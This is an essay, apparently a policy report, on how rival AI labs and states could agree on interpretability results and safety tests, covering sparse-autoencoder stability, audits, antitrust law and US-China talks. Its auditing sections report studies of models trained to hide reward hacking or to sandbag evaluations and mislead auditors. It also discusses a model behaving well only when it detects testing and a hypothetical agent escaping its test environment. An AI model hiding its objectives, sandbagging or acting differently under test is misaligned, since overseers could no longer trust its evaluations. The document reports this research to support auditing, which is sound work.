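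Leask and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. They trained a second autoencoder on the features of a large dictionary, and it broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into science, fame, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. They also moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing some information entirely. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about whether a model has an Einstein feature, and each could be right about its own dictionary.

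### Newer evidence on stability

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) is more encouraging, though it doesn't overturn these findings. It argues that a model does have a fixed set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes and returned in the largest dictionaries. If the theory is right, rivals with large dictionaries should at least agree on the common features. But neither model tested writes text, so the result may not carry over to chatbots.

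Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries for GPT-2 that differed only in their random start. They compared only the direction each feature adds to the model's activity, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to things like punctuation and fragments of words.

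Gerasimov and colleagues found, however, that unstable features tend to lie in the same region of the model's activity from one dictionary to the next, even though each dictionary divides that region differently. The features are therefore not just noise. Suppose laboratory A again has (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while laboratory B now has (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). None of A's directions has a cosine above 0.67 with any of B's, so by the 0.7 rule the laboratories share no features. Yet each can produce any pattern the other can by adding and subtracting multiples of its own directions. Rivals may find it easier to agree on which region a model uses than on the features within it.

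Rivals also can't assume that two dictionaries contain the same features because both work well. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on only 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well, but just 2% of its features strictly matched features in the larger-data dictionary. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

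### Probes against autoencoders

A probe avoids much of this trouble, because two laboratories can agree on the labelled examples before either measures anything. Probes also seem to work at least as well as sparse autoencoders when researchers know what they are looking for. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. On average, autoencoder features didn't help when examples were scarce, unbalanced, wrongly labelled or unlike the ones in the final test, although the team had expected them to. Under ordinary conditions, adding autoencoder probes to a researcher's options made the results slightly worse.

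Autoencoders have done better in some other studies, partly because of what they were compared with. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, Kantamneni and colleagues saw an apparent advantage from combining autoencoder features across a whole text, but it shrank when ordinary probes could also use the whole text. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) also found that autoencoders made poor probes on artificial data whose true features were known in advance.

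Rivals could also combine the two methods. Each could search for unexpected patterns with its own dictionaries, and they could then agree on a probe for any pattern that both take seriously.

### Finding a planted secret

Rivals could dispute a real model's features indefinitely, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers get around this by planting a secret in a model and asking other people to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send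 the model prompts.

This suggests that an outsider needs more than a customer's access, though a competitor is unlikely to get either the weights or the data. The fourth team lacked both, and a test with one model and four teams can't show which mattered more.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests, and tried to mislead the investigators. The investigators could examine the models' internals but judged only one of the five correctly. When they could also train the models, they got two right, which is still worse than guessing. A developer that wanted to fool a rival's auditors would behave more like the team that prepared these models.

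*AuditBench* turns the contest into a repeatable test, with 56 altered models and 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many passages, which the target model continued as plain text rather than as a conversation.

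Tools that work on the model's internals did less well. Sparse autoencoders rarely helped, although for some models with a hidden bias against AI regulation they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Three other tools did even better on those models. When another tool altered the model's activity to make it more honest, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because of false confessions.

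A developer of closed models might welcome these results, since the best tool needs unusual control over the model's input but not its weights. But the results aren't conclusive, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours through narrow training and the agent often failed to use good evidence. In one case the autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, where the model was cheating on tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

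One developer can hide a behaviour in an open model, have a rival look for it, and then reveal the answer. This appeals to rivals because they can agree on whether the search succeeded. It tests the rival's auditing methods but provides no direct evidence about either company's product.

### What counts as an explanation

Researchers also have disagreements separate from those of their employers. Early work in *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to reconstruct a model's internal steps, appeared mostly on blogs and forums. Academics who studied the insides of language models were largely unaware of it, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that the field still needs philosophers' help to clarify its concepts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*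 (2025) proposes a demanding definition of an explanation. Among other things, an explanation must trace the causes inside the model from beginning to end and be possible to refute. A probe result alone wouldn't qualify, because a model may contain information that it never uses.

It can be hard to agree even on what a paper claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) had seven language models classify claims from interpretability research. Their agreement on the type of method was 0.66, where 1 is perfect, but their agreement on the strength of the claim was 0.56, below the 0.6 set in advance as substantial agreement. In the main analysis, 53.5% of claims went further than the method allowed. When the same model repeated the work with a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9%. The models had no commercial interest in the result, so competing companies will probably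 agree less.

Shared benchmarks can help rivals agree by scoring methods on the same tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) tests whether a method can find the parts of a model that matter most for a task, and whether it can find where the model holds a particular piece of information. For the second test, entrants submit a location and a way of reading it (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). The organisers then alter the information at that location and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. A method trained on labelled examples did best, while autoencoder features did no better than the raw numbers in the model's activity.

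*SAEBench* (2025) scores the dictionaries themselves, and Neuronpedia hosts its results. Chanin, who had helped to build the benchmark, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. One of the two tests how selectively a researcher can disrupt a single category by removing features. At one setting, its score for the same dictionary typically varied by 23% from run to run. At another, the score fell as training went on, as if an untrained dictionary were better than a trained one. The most reliable measure was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, but even that one was poor at distinguishing similar dictionaries.

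A good score may not mean much either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries with part of their contents left random scored within 3 to 8% of fully trained ones on one probing test. Still, because anyone can rerun *SAEBench*, Chanin could expose its faults, and a rival could do the same.

### A number in place of a label

Perhaps rivals could predict how switching off a feature changes a model's output, instead of trying to agree on the feature's label. Each side can calculate the change alone, and their numbers should match even if they label the feature differently.

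If *x* is the model's activity, *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and *d*ᵢ is its direction, then switching the feature off leaves *x* − *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. The rest of the model runs as usual. The change in the probability of an output *y* is

Δ = P(*y* | *x* − *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ) − P(*y* | *x*)

Suppose a model is choosing between a Chinese word with a score of 2 and an English word with a score of 1. It turns each score *s* into *e*ˢ and divides by the total, which gives the Chinese word a probability of 73%. Switching off the feature lowers the Chinese word's score to −1, so its probability drops to 12% and Δ is −0.61. Both laboratories get this value even if one calls the feature "Chinese text" and the other calls it "East Asian scripts".

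Rivals do have to agree on what turning a feature "off" means. In the two-number model whose activity was (3.1, 3.9), subtracting the active feature left about (0.11, −0.08). A researcher could instead rebuild the activity from the dictionary without that feature, which would leave (0, 0). The two methods can give different values of Δ.

A more serious limit is that if both laboratories run the same calculation on the same files, their agreement shows only that neither made a mistake or lied. The geometers and physicists who counted curves learned more from their matching numbers because they had used unrelated methods. Laboratories could come closer to that independence by training separate dictionaries, switching off their own versions of a feature and comparing the effects.

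Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this with two models that process images. Li compared the models' whole outputs, but the test is easier to see with a single probability:

ε = (Δ_B − Δ_A)² / Δ_A²

A pair of features passes if ε is at most 0.25. For example, if laboratory A gets −0.61, the pair passes if laboratory B gets −0.40 (ε = 0.12) but fails if B gets −0.25 (ε = 0.35). Li trained five dictionaries in each of three settings and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting. A match is close if both cosines are above 0.7.

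| Model and layer | All matched pairs that passed | Close matches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 70% | 89% |

When Li shuffled the matches at random, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, so agreement between separate dictionaries is unlikely to be luck. But disagreement is common, even among features that look alike. For a rival to get the same number, a developer has to hand over the exact direction, or the two sides must first check that their features match closely. Asking the rival to "switch off your Chinese feature" isn't enough. Language models may give different results from these image models.

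Coarser claims may hold up better. *PhysSAE* (2026) examined small networks that solve physics equations. Different random starts produced quite different dictionaries, but a measure of how widely causal effects were spread stayed stable when the networks themselves were retrained.

### Where the number isn't enough

For a closed model, a rival has to rely on the owner's report of Δ. To check it, the rival would need either a third party that both sides trusted with the weights or a sealed instrument like the information barriers used in nuclear inspections.

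Even if a model is open, its developer can choose which examples to publish. Suppose that switching off a feature lowers the probability of a Chinese word by 0.61 on 5 prompts out of 100 and does nothing on the rest. The average change is only −0.03, but if the developer publishes just those five prompts, a rival who reruns them will confirm every number. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that researchers can also get a substantially different circuit by swapping in examples with the same meaning. The rival should therefore pick the prompts, or the two sides should draw them at random after the developer has committed to a claim.

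Effects that have several possible causes are harder to deal with. If either of two features is enough to make the model write Chinese, switching off only one changes nothing, and the model stops writing Chinese only when both are off. A developer could therefore truthfully report that Δ is zero for a feature that helps cause dangerous behaviour.

Several explanations may also fit the same results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of how they performed a simple logical task. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Larger models probably allow even more explanations.

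Disagreement over a label matters when a decision depends on it. Imagine that a developer switches off a pattern it calls "test awareness", and its model misbehaves in 10% of safety tests instead of 2%. A rival confirms both figures but thinks the pattern means "this is fiction". If the developer is right, the model had behaved well because it detected that it was being tested, so the ordinary tests understated the danger. Under the rival's reading, the model may have misbehaved only because it mistook a story for reality. Δ can't settle this because it fits both labels, but the two sides can look for a prediction on which the labels differ. For instance, the rival's label implies that the pattern should be active when the model reads a novel, which both sides can check. As they test more predictions, the label would rest on more results that each side had calculated, though some ambiguity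 would remain.

### Interpretability results under the six conditions

For open-weight models, intervention predictions meet most of the conditions. Each laboratory can calculate them alone, use them in its own research and check anyone else's. They reveal nothing about a secret model, because everyone already has the weights. Anyone who reran the calculation would discover a false number, so embarrassment may be a sufficient penalty. Both sides gain better-tested methods to use on their own products. Neuronpedia could keep the agreed predictions.

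Labels are a weaker basis for agreement, even on open models, because a rival can check only the predictions that follow from them. Any laboratory can still use another's labels as a starting point.

A rival can't check the label or the number for a closed model, so even a high penalty for lying wouldn't make a reassuring result believable. The 2025 audit suggests that a thorough check might require the training data as well as the weights. The developer would be handing over both mainly for its competitor's benefit, so it has little reason to agree unless its customers or a government insist.

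## Secrecy, competition law and state rivalry

A developer that lets a competitor check a claim about a closed model will usually reveal much more than whether the claim is true. A competitor invited to test an unreleased model learns from the invitation alone that the model exists and roughly when it will go on sale. The test results show where the model is strong. An incident report may describe an unannounced product.

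Two companies might accept these losses if each learned as much as it gave away. Their customers could still object, because rivals who know each other's plans are under less pressure to compete. If Google knew that OpenAI would release nothing before June, it could safely postpone its own next model.

### What competition law allows

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts mostly apply one of two standards. Agreements to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, so the court presumes harm and won't consider a justification. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

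Safety doesn't automatically count as a benefit under competition law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's ban on members bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court rejected this defense because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. AI developers would therefore do better to argue that a shared test improves their products than to argue that competition makes developers reckless.

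Felstead thinks that most joint safety work, including testing each other's models and exchanging incident reports, would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. The danger is that the companies might share other information along with the technical findings, such as release dates or pricing plans.

Congress has given joint research some antitrust protection. Under a 1984 law, which it extended in 1993, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and the law's definition of such ventures covers testing and the exchange of research data. Partners who notify the government can also limit what a successful plaintiff recovers to actual losses, instead of three times that amount. However, the law protects companies that are making or carrying out a contract, so it may not cover an informal exchange between researchers.

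It doesn't protect agreements to restrict output either, and a joint pause in development could be one. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer should stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers should then pause similar work. Felstead considers four versions of the plan:

| How developers come to pause | Risk under Section 1 |
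|---|---|
| Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, because a court may see a restriction on output |
| Each promises a common auditor to pause if any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defense |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

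A shared test is most useful for changing what developers do if they have agreed in advance how each will respond to a given score, but that agreement is the part of the arrangement most likely to be illegal. A government could impose the same rule without creating any problem under the Sherman Act.

Companies have little official guidance on which collaborations with competitors are lawful. In 2000 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines that included "safety zones" for collaborations very unlikely to do harm. One zone covered partners with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered research if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it. The largest AI developers would have struggled to qualify for either. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice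 and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) responded to a request for views on new guidance that February, and the agencies were still revising the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

A company can ask the Department of Justice for a *business review*, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue over the company's plan. The department may decline to say, and it can change its mind later. Felstead suspects that AI developers haven't asked for one because an unclear answer would leave them worse off.

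He argues that uncertainty about the law is enough to deter even legal cooperation. Anthropic has asked regulators for clarification, which supports his argument. But Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models in 2025 without any exemption, so the law can't fully explain why the companies share so little. The law also gives a company a convenient reason to keep something secret when it would rather not share it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise thinks that existing law leaves developers more room for safety work than the public debate suggests.

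### The lawsuit over slowing down

That debate intensified on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between the developers or at least allow them. The government wouldn't have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Altman didn't think the companies had to wait for a waiver.

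Six days after the essay, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make a subscription worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies lobbying for regulation or an exemption.

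*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also point to a remark by OpenAI's policy chief that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind was by then several weeks old. Nothing in the complaint comes from leaked emails or secret meetings. The case may depend on whether this evidence amounts to an agreement. Courts have held that companies don't break Section 1 merely by watching and matching each other, as Felstead notes, so the plaintiffs have to show more than similar opinions.

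The case concerns the pace of development, but it could also affect developers who only want to share tests. The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If a court accepts this, a cautious lawyer may advise the next company not to ask whether a joint test is legal.

The request also met strong political opposition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). According to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration thinks the leading companies want to keep others out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some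 senators had tried to add an exemption to defense legislation (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. The experts considered whether safety cooperation already fits within existing law or regulators need to give clearer guidance. Guidance would suit joint testing because it could reassure the testers without allowing rivals to restrain one another. But it does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who brought the September case.

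A narrower exemption might avoid both problems. In 2015 Congress allowed companies to exchange information about cybersecurity threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar rule for information and assistance that help prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from frontier models. Felstead favours this approach. The draft rule would clearly cover a shared test for biological weapons, but its wording is loose enough that companies might claim a joint slowdown was also "assistance" in reducing a risk. Congress would have to specify whether the exemption covers a slowdown.

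### A body answerable to both sides

Rivals can limit what they learn about each other by giving the shared artifact to a third party. *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, 2001) added *boundary organisations* to boundary objects and standardised packages as a third way of linking scientists with politicians. A boundary organisation includes people from both sides and professionals who mediate between them. It gives both sides a reason to produce and use shared objects, and it is accountable to both.

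The scientists and politicians Guston studied mostly needed each other. Siobhán O'Mahony and Beth Bechky later extended the idea to parties with conflicting interests, namely volunteers who wrote open-source software and companies that wanted to use it. The volunteers set up non-profit foundations that could sign contracts with the companies while leaving the volunteers in control of the code.

Suppose OpenAI and Google each gave such a body a secret test and access to an unreleased model. The body could run both tests on both models and tell each company only how its own model did. Neither company would see the other's questions, model or release date. The body could warn a government if a model reached a dangerous score, without obliging the other company to pause. The companies would therefore avoid the promises that make a common auditor legally risky.

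Three kinds of organisation already do part of this work:

| | Who pays | Who has access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Members see what other members choose to share | The forum publishes general guidance, and what members exchange stays largely private |
| Outside evaluators | Developers, donors or both | Evaluators see what each developer allows | Evaluators, within the terms they accept in return for access |
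| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Mostly what developers grant voluntarily | The government, which can also keep results secret |

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but Felstead found very few public details of how it works. The forum is well placed to pass warnings quickly between members, but it is accountable only to them, and none of them was a Chinese developer.

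Outside evaluators can be more independent, and some get deep access, as SecureBio did when it tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. But a developer can decline to invite them back. Government institutes don't depend on the companies for money, and the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. But each institute answers to its own government, so a foreign developer has good reason to worry about where its secrets will go.

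None of the three is fully accountable to two rivals at once. A better custodian would need a budget that no single member could cut and a right to publish that every member had accepted before seeing any results.

### The people in between

An organisation's independence depends partly on the people who carry information between organisations. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni led the 2025 paper in which researchers from several competing companies called for models' reasoning to stay readable.

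The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives two conflicting accounts of the firings. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

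An outsider can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Under either account, people whose work included dealing with an evaluator lost their jobs in a dispute about sensitive information. Colleagues who aren't sure what was allowed will probably tell evaluators less. A written agreement between the developer and the evaluator could list what staff may disclose and let someone outside the company settle disputes. It would also protect the company, since an employee who ignored the list would have no excuse.

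### Announcing a discovery without the method

Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated that December without telling the public how each had made its discovery. In their joint statement on cryptography, they named no algorithms and said only that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

On its own, this would have been hard to judge. But the companies had told the US government first, and the government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards. The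 public therefore received the conclusion without the details behind it, but governments that had been told more vouched for it.

The arrangement worked partly because both companies could trust the same government with a dangerous secret. DeepSeek could hardly have sent its findings to Washington on the same terms, and a Chinese bank has less reason than a British one to accept Washington's assurances. The statement also raised few competition law concerns because neither company promised to hold back a product.

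Announcing a model's dangerous behaviour in this way would be harder, because experts may examine the same readout of the model's internals and disagree about what it means, whereas a cryptographer can check an attack by seeing whether it works. Even in cryptography, secrecy has a drawback, since people who run other systems can't yet tell exactly which of those systems are exposed. The two companies evidently thought that publishing the details would help attackers more than defenders.

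### Four risks for rival states

Governments can't sue each other under the Sherman Act, but they have more to lose from sharing than companies do. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rival states work together on AI safety. The research may make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It may help the rival more than the state that shares it. Working together may also expose secrets unrelated to AI, such as a power grid's weak points, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by planting a hidden flaw in software that both states will use.

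The second risk has a precedent. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998. In 2015, a team there led by Kaiming He introduced *residual networks*, a way of building deep neural networks that greatly advanced the field. Both countries gained, but an American official worried about China's progress might not regard the laboratory as a success.

Bucknall and colleagues apply the four risks to four areas of technical work. In condensed form, their assessment is:

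| Area | Makes AI more capable | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Rarely | Rarely, if both sides already know the facts in question | Possibly, if inspectors enter data centres | A hidden flaw could let a cheat pass |
| Shared protocols | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly, if they avoid security topics | A state could bend the rules in its own favour |
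| Infrastructure | Possibly, since others can reuse the tools | Possibly, though both sides have the tools | Sometimes | Misuse and tampering |
| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Yes, through methods for raising performance | Yes, for weapons and hacking | Yes, when rivals test models together |

Verification methods expose few secrets because they confirm a claim that someone has already made. An inspector checking a developer's claim that a model learned from a certain dataset needs only a yes or a no, whereas one trying to discover what data the model learned from may find other valuable information. Governments could similarly check how much computing power a developer used for training, which would reveal little about how to build a better model.

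Joint development is also more useful here than in the other areas, because a state is more likely to trust an instrument that it helped to build. The danger is that a rival could design the instrument so that it can cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. Data centres remain difficult to inspect because a visitor who comes to count chips may also notice the security arrangements. The methods are also immature, and formal proofs about software don't yet work for large language models.

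**Shared protocols** do well for the simpler reason that they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident or how to report one. They could also agree on standards for protecting a model's weights without describing their defences, much as countries use common cryptographic standards while keeping their systems private. Experts nominated by 30 countries, including the United States and China, have already worked together on a scientific review of AI safety.

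The main danger with protocols is that states and companies could use them to promote rules that suit their own industries, as they have long done through standards bodies. A protocol could also be so general that everyone can sign it without doing anything differently.

**Infrastructure** ranges from harmless to sensitive. Sharing Britain's Inspect software reveals very little, but a shared cluster of powerful chips could be used to train dangerous models as well as test safe ones.

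Cooperation on **evaluations** is riskiest when they concern the most serious dangers. To find out the most a model can do, testers look for ways to raise its performance, and those methods also work outside the test. Telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A realistic test for hacking or weapons may also reveal what a government knows about those subjects. Rivals can more safely work together on tests for false or biased answers, on performance in different languages and on the general science of measurement. Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation on evaluations needs more care, but they don't advise against it.

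They don't assess interpretability, but their criteria would separate research on open-weight models from readouts of a closed frontier model. Open-weight research doesn't expose a secret model, and both sides can use the results. It belongs roughly with infrastructure, since the methods can also improve products, as Alibaba's work on Qwen showed. Readouts from a closed frontier model would be riskier to share than most evaluations, because they could reveal how the developer trains and monitors it, and a hostile state could use that knowledge to evade the monitors. A sealed instrument that confirmed one stated fact about the model's internals would count as verification, but researchers would first have to agree on which internal facts are well enough established to confirm.

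This ranking covers only risk, because Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits for later work. An area can therefore rank well because it contains nothing worth protecting. The case for verification being useful as well as safe is stronger, since governments that distrust each other can't rely on an agreement unless they can verify compliance.

### What governments agreed to in autumn 2026

The United States and China now have a forum for discussing such work. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). At a second meeting, in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) notes that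 Trump gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control".

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The two governments therefore have a loose phrase that each can explain to its own public, but so far no published text that commits either to share tests, tools or results.

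The incident channel comes closest to a shared artifact. Its value will depend on what each side thinks it must report. If an American company's agent broke out of its test environment but harmed nobody, American officials might call it a near miss and say nothing, while Chinese officials might think they should have been told within the hour. Bucknall and colleagues have definitions such as that of a reportable incident in mind when they recommend shared protocols.

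Three wider initiatives followed in November:

- The *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security* has the most specific promises. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.
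- The *Manchester Compact* is a British proposal, which the UK Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents as well as independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027, so it commits nobody yet.
- The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This was an appeal, and no country has to share anything because of it.

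Only the Paris Call currently asks its signatories to share anything, and each signatory can decide when outside testing is appropriate. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it despite being direct competitors, so either can cite it when it wants an alert from the other.

### Whether the artifacts can come first

A sceptic could repeat the objection to nuclear monitoring, that governments cooperate when their leaders want to and then find or build the instruments they need. The AI incident channel, like the Joint Verification Experiment, came out of a summit.

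Years of sharing papers and methods did not stop the American and Chinese governments from treating AI as a contest, which also supports the sceptic. American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and by 2017 China had overtaken Britain as the most common foreign partner on American papers about AI safety. But the two governments held no dedicated talks on AI until May 2024, and the United States tightened its controls on chip exports in the meantime.

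Artifacts may even help governments avoid a decision. A minister can announce a joint workshop on testing without accepting any limit, and companies can do the same with a joint paper.

The best reply is that instruments can't make a leader want an agreement, but they affect whether the leader can get one in time. Suppose that for three years after a frightening incident, two governments are willing to accept limits, and that they need two years to negotiate. If scientists need five years to build and test an instrument for checking compliance, and start only after the incident, the governments will have lost interest before it is ready. If the instrument already exists, the governments can finish negotiating with a year to spare. These figures are invented, but seismologists prepared for a ban on nuclear tests for almost two decades before governments opened negotiations, which then took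 about two years.

Preparation can be worthwhile even if the opportunity is unlikely in any given year. With a 10% chance each year, the chance of at least one opportunity in ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Better instruments may also make new agreements possible. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that rivals often fail to agree because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose the inspected side to attack. If inspectors have to walk through a data centre to confirm how much computing power a developer used, a government may refuse even though it would honour the limit, but it might accept a sealed meter that reports only the total.

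The reply works best when both governments want a limit and fear that the other will cheat. It is weak when one of them expects to win the race and doesn't want a limit. Outsiders can seldom tell which situation applies, so it makes sense to start with the easiest work and the work that will take longest. Agreeing on a common definition of an incident takes little effort, and the new channel already needs one. Meters for computing power will take years to develop, and governments could begin testing them on data centres that hold no secrets.
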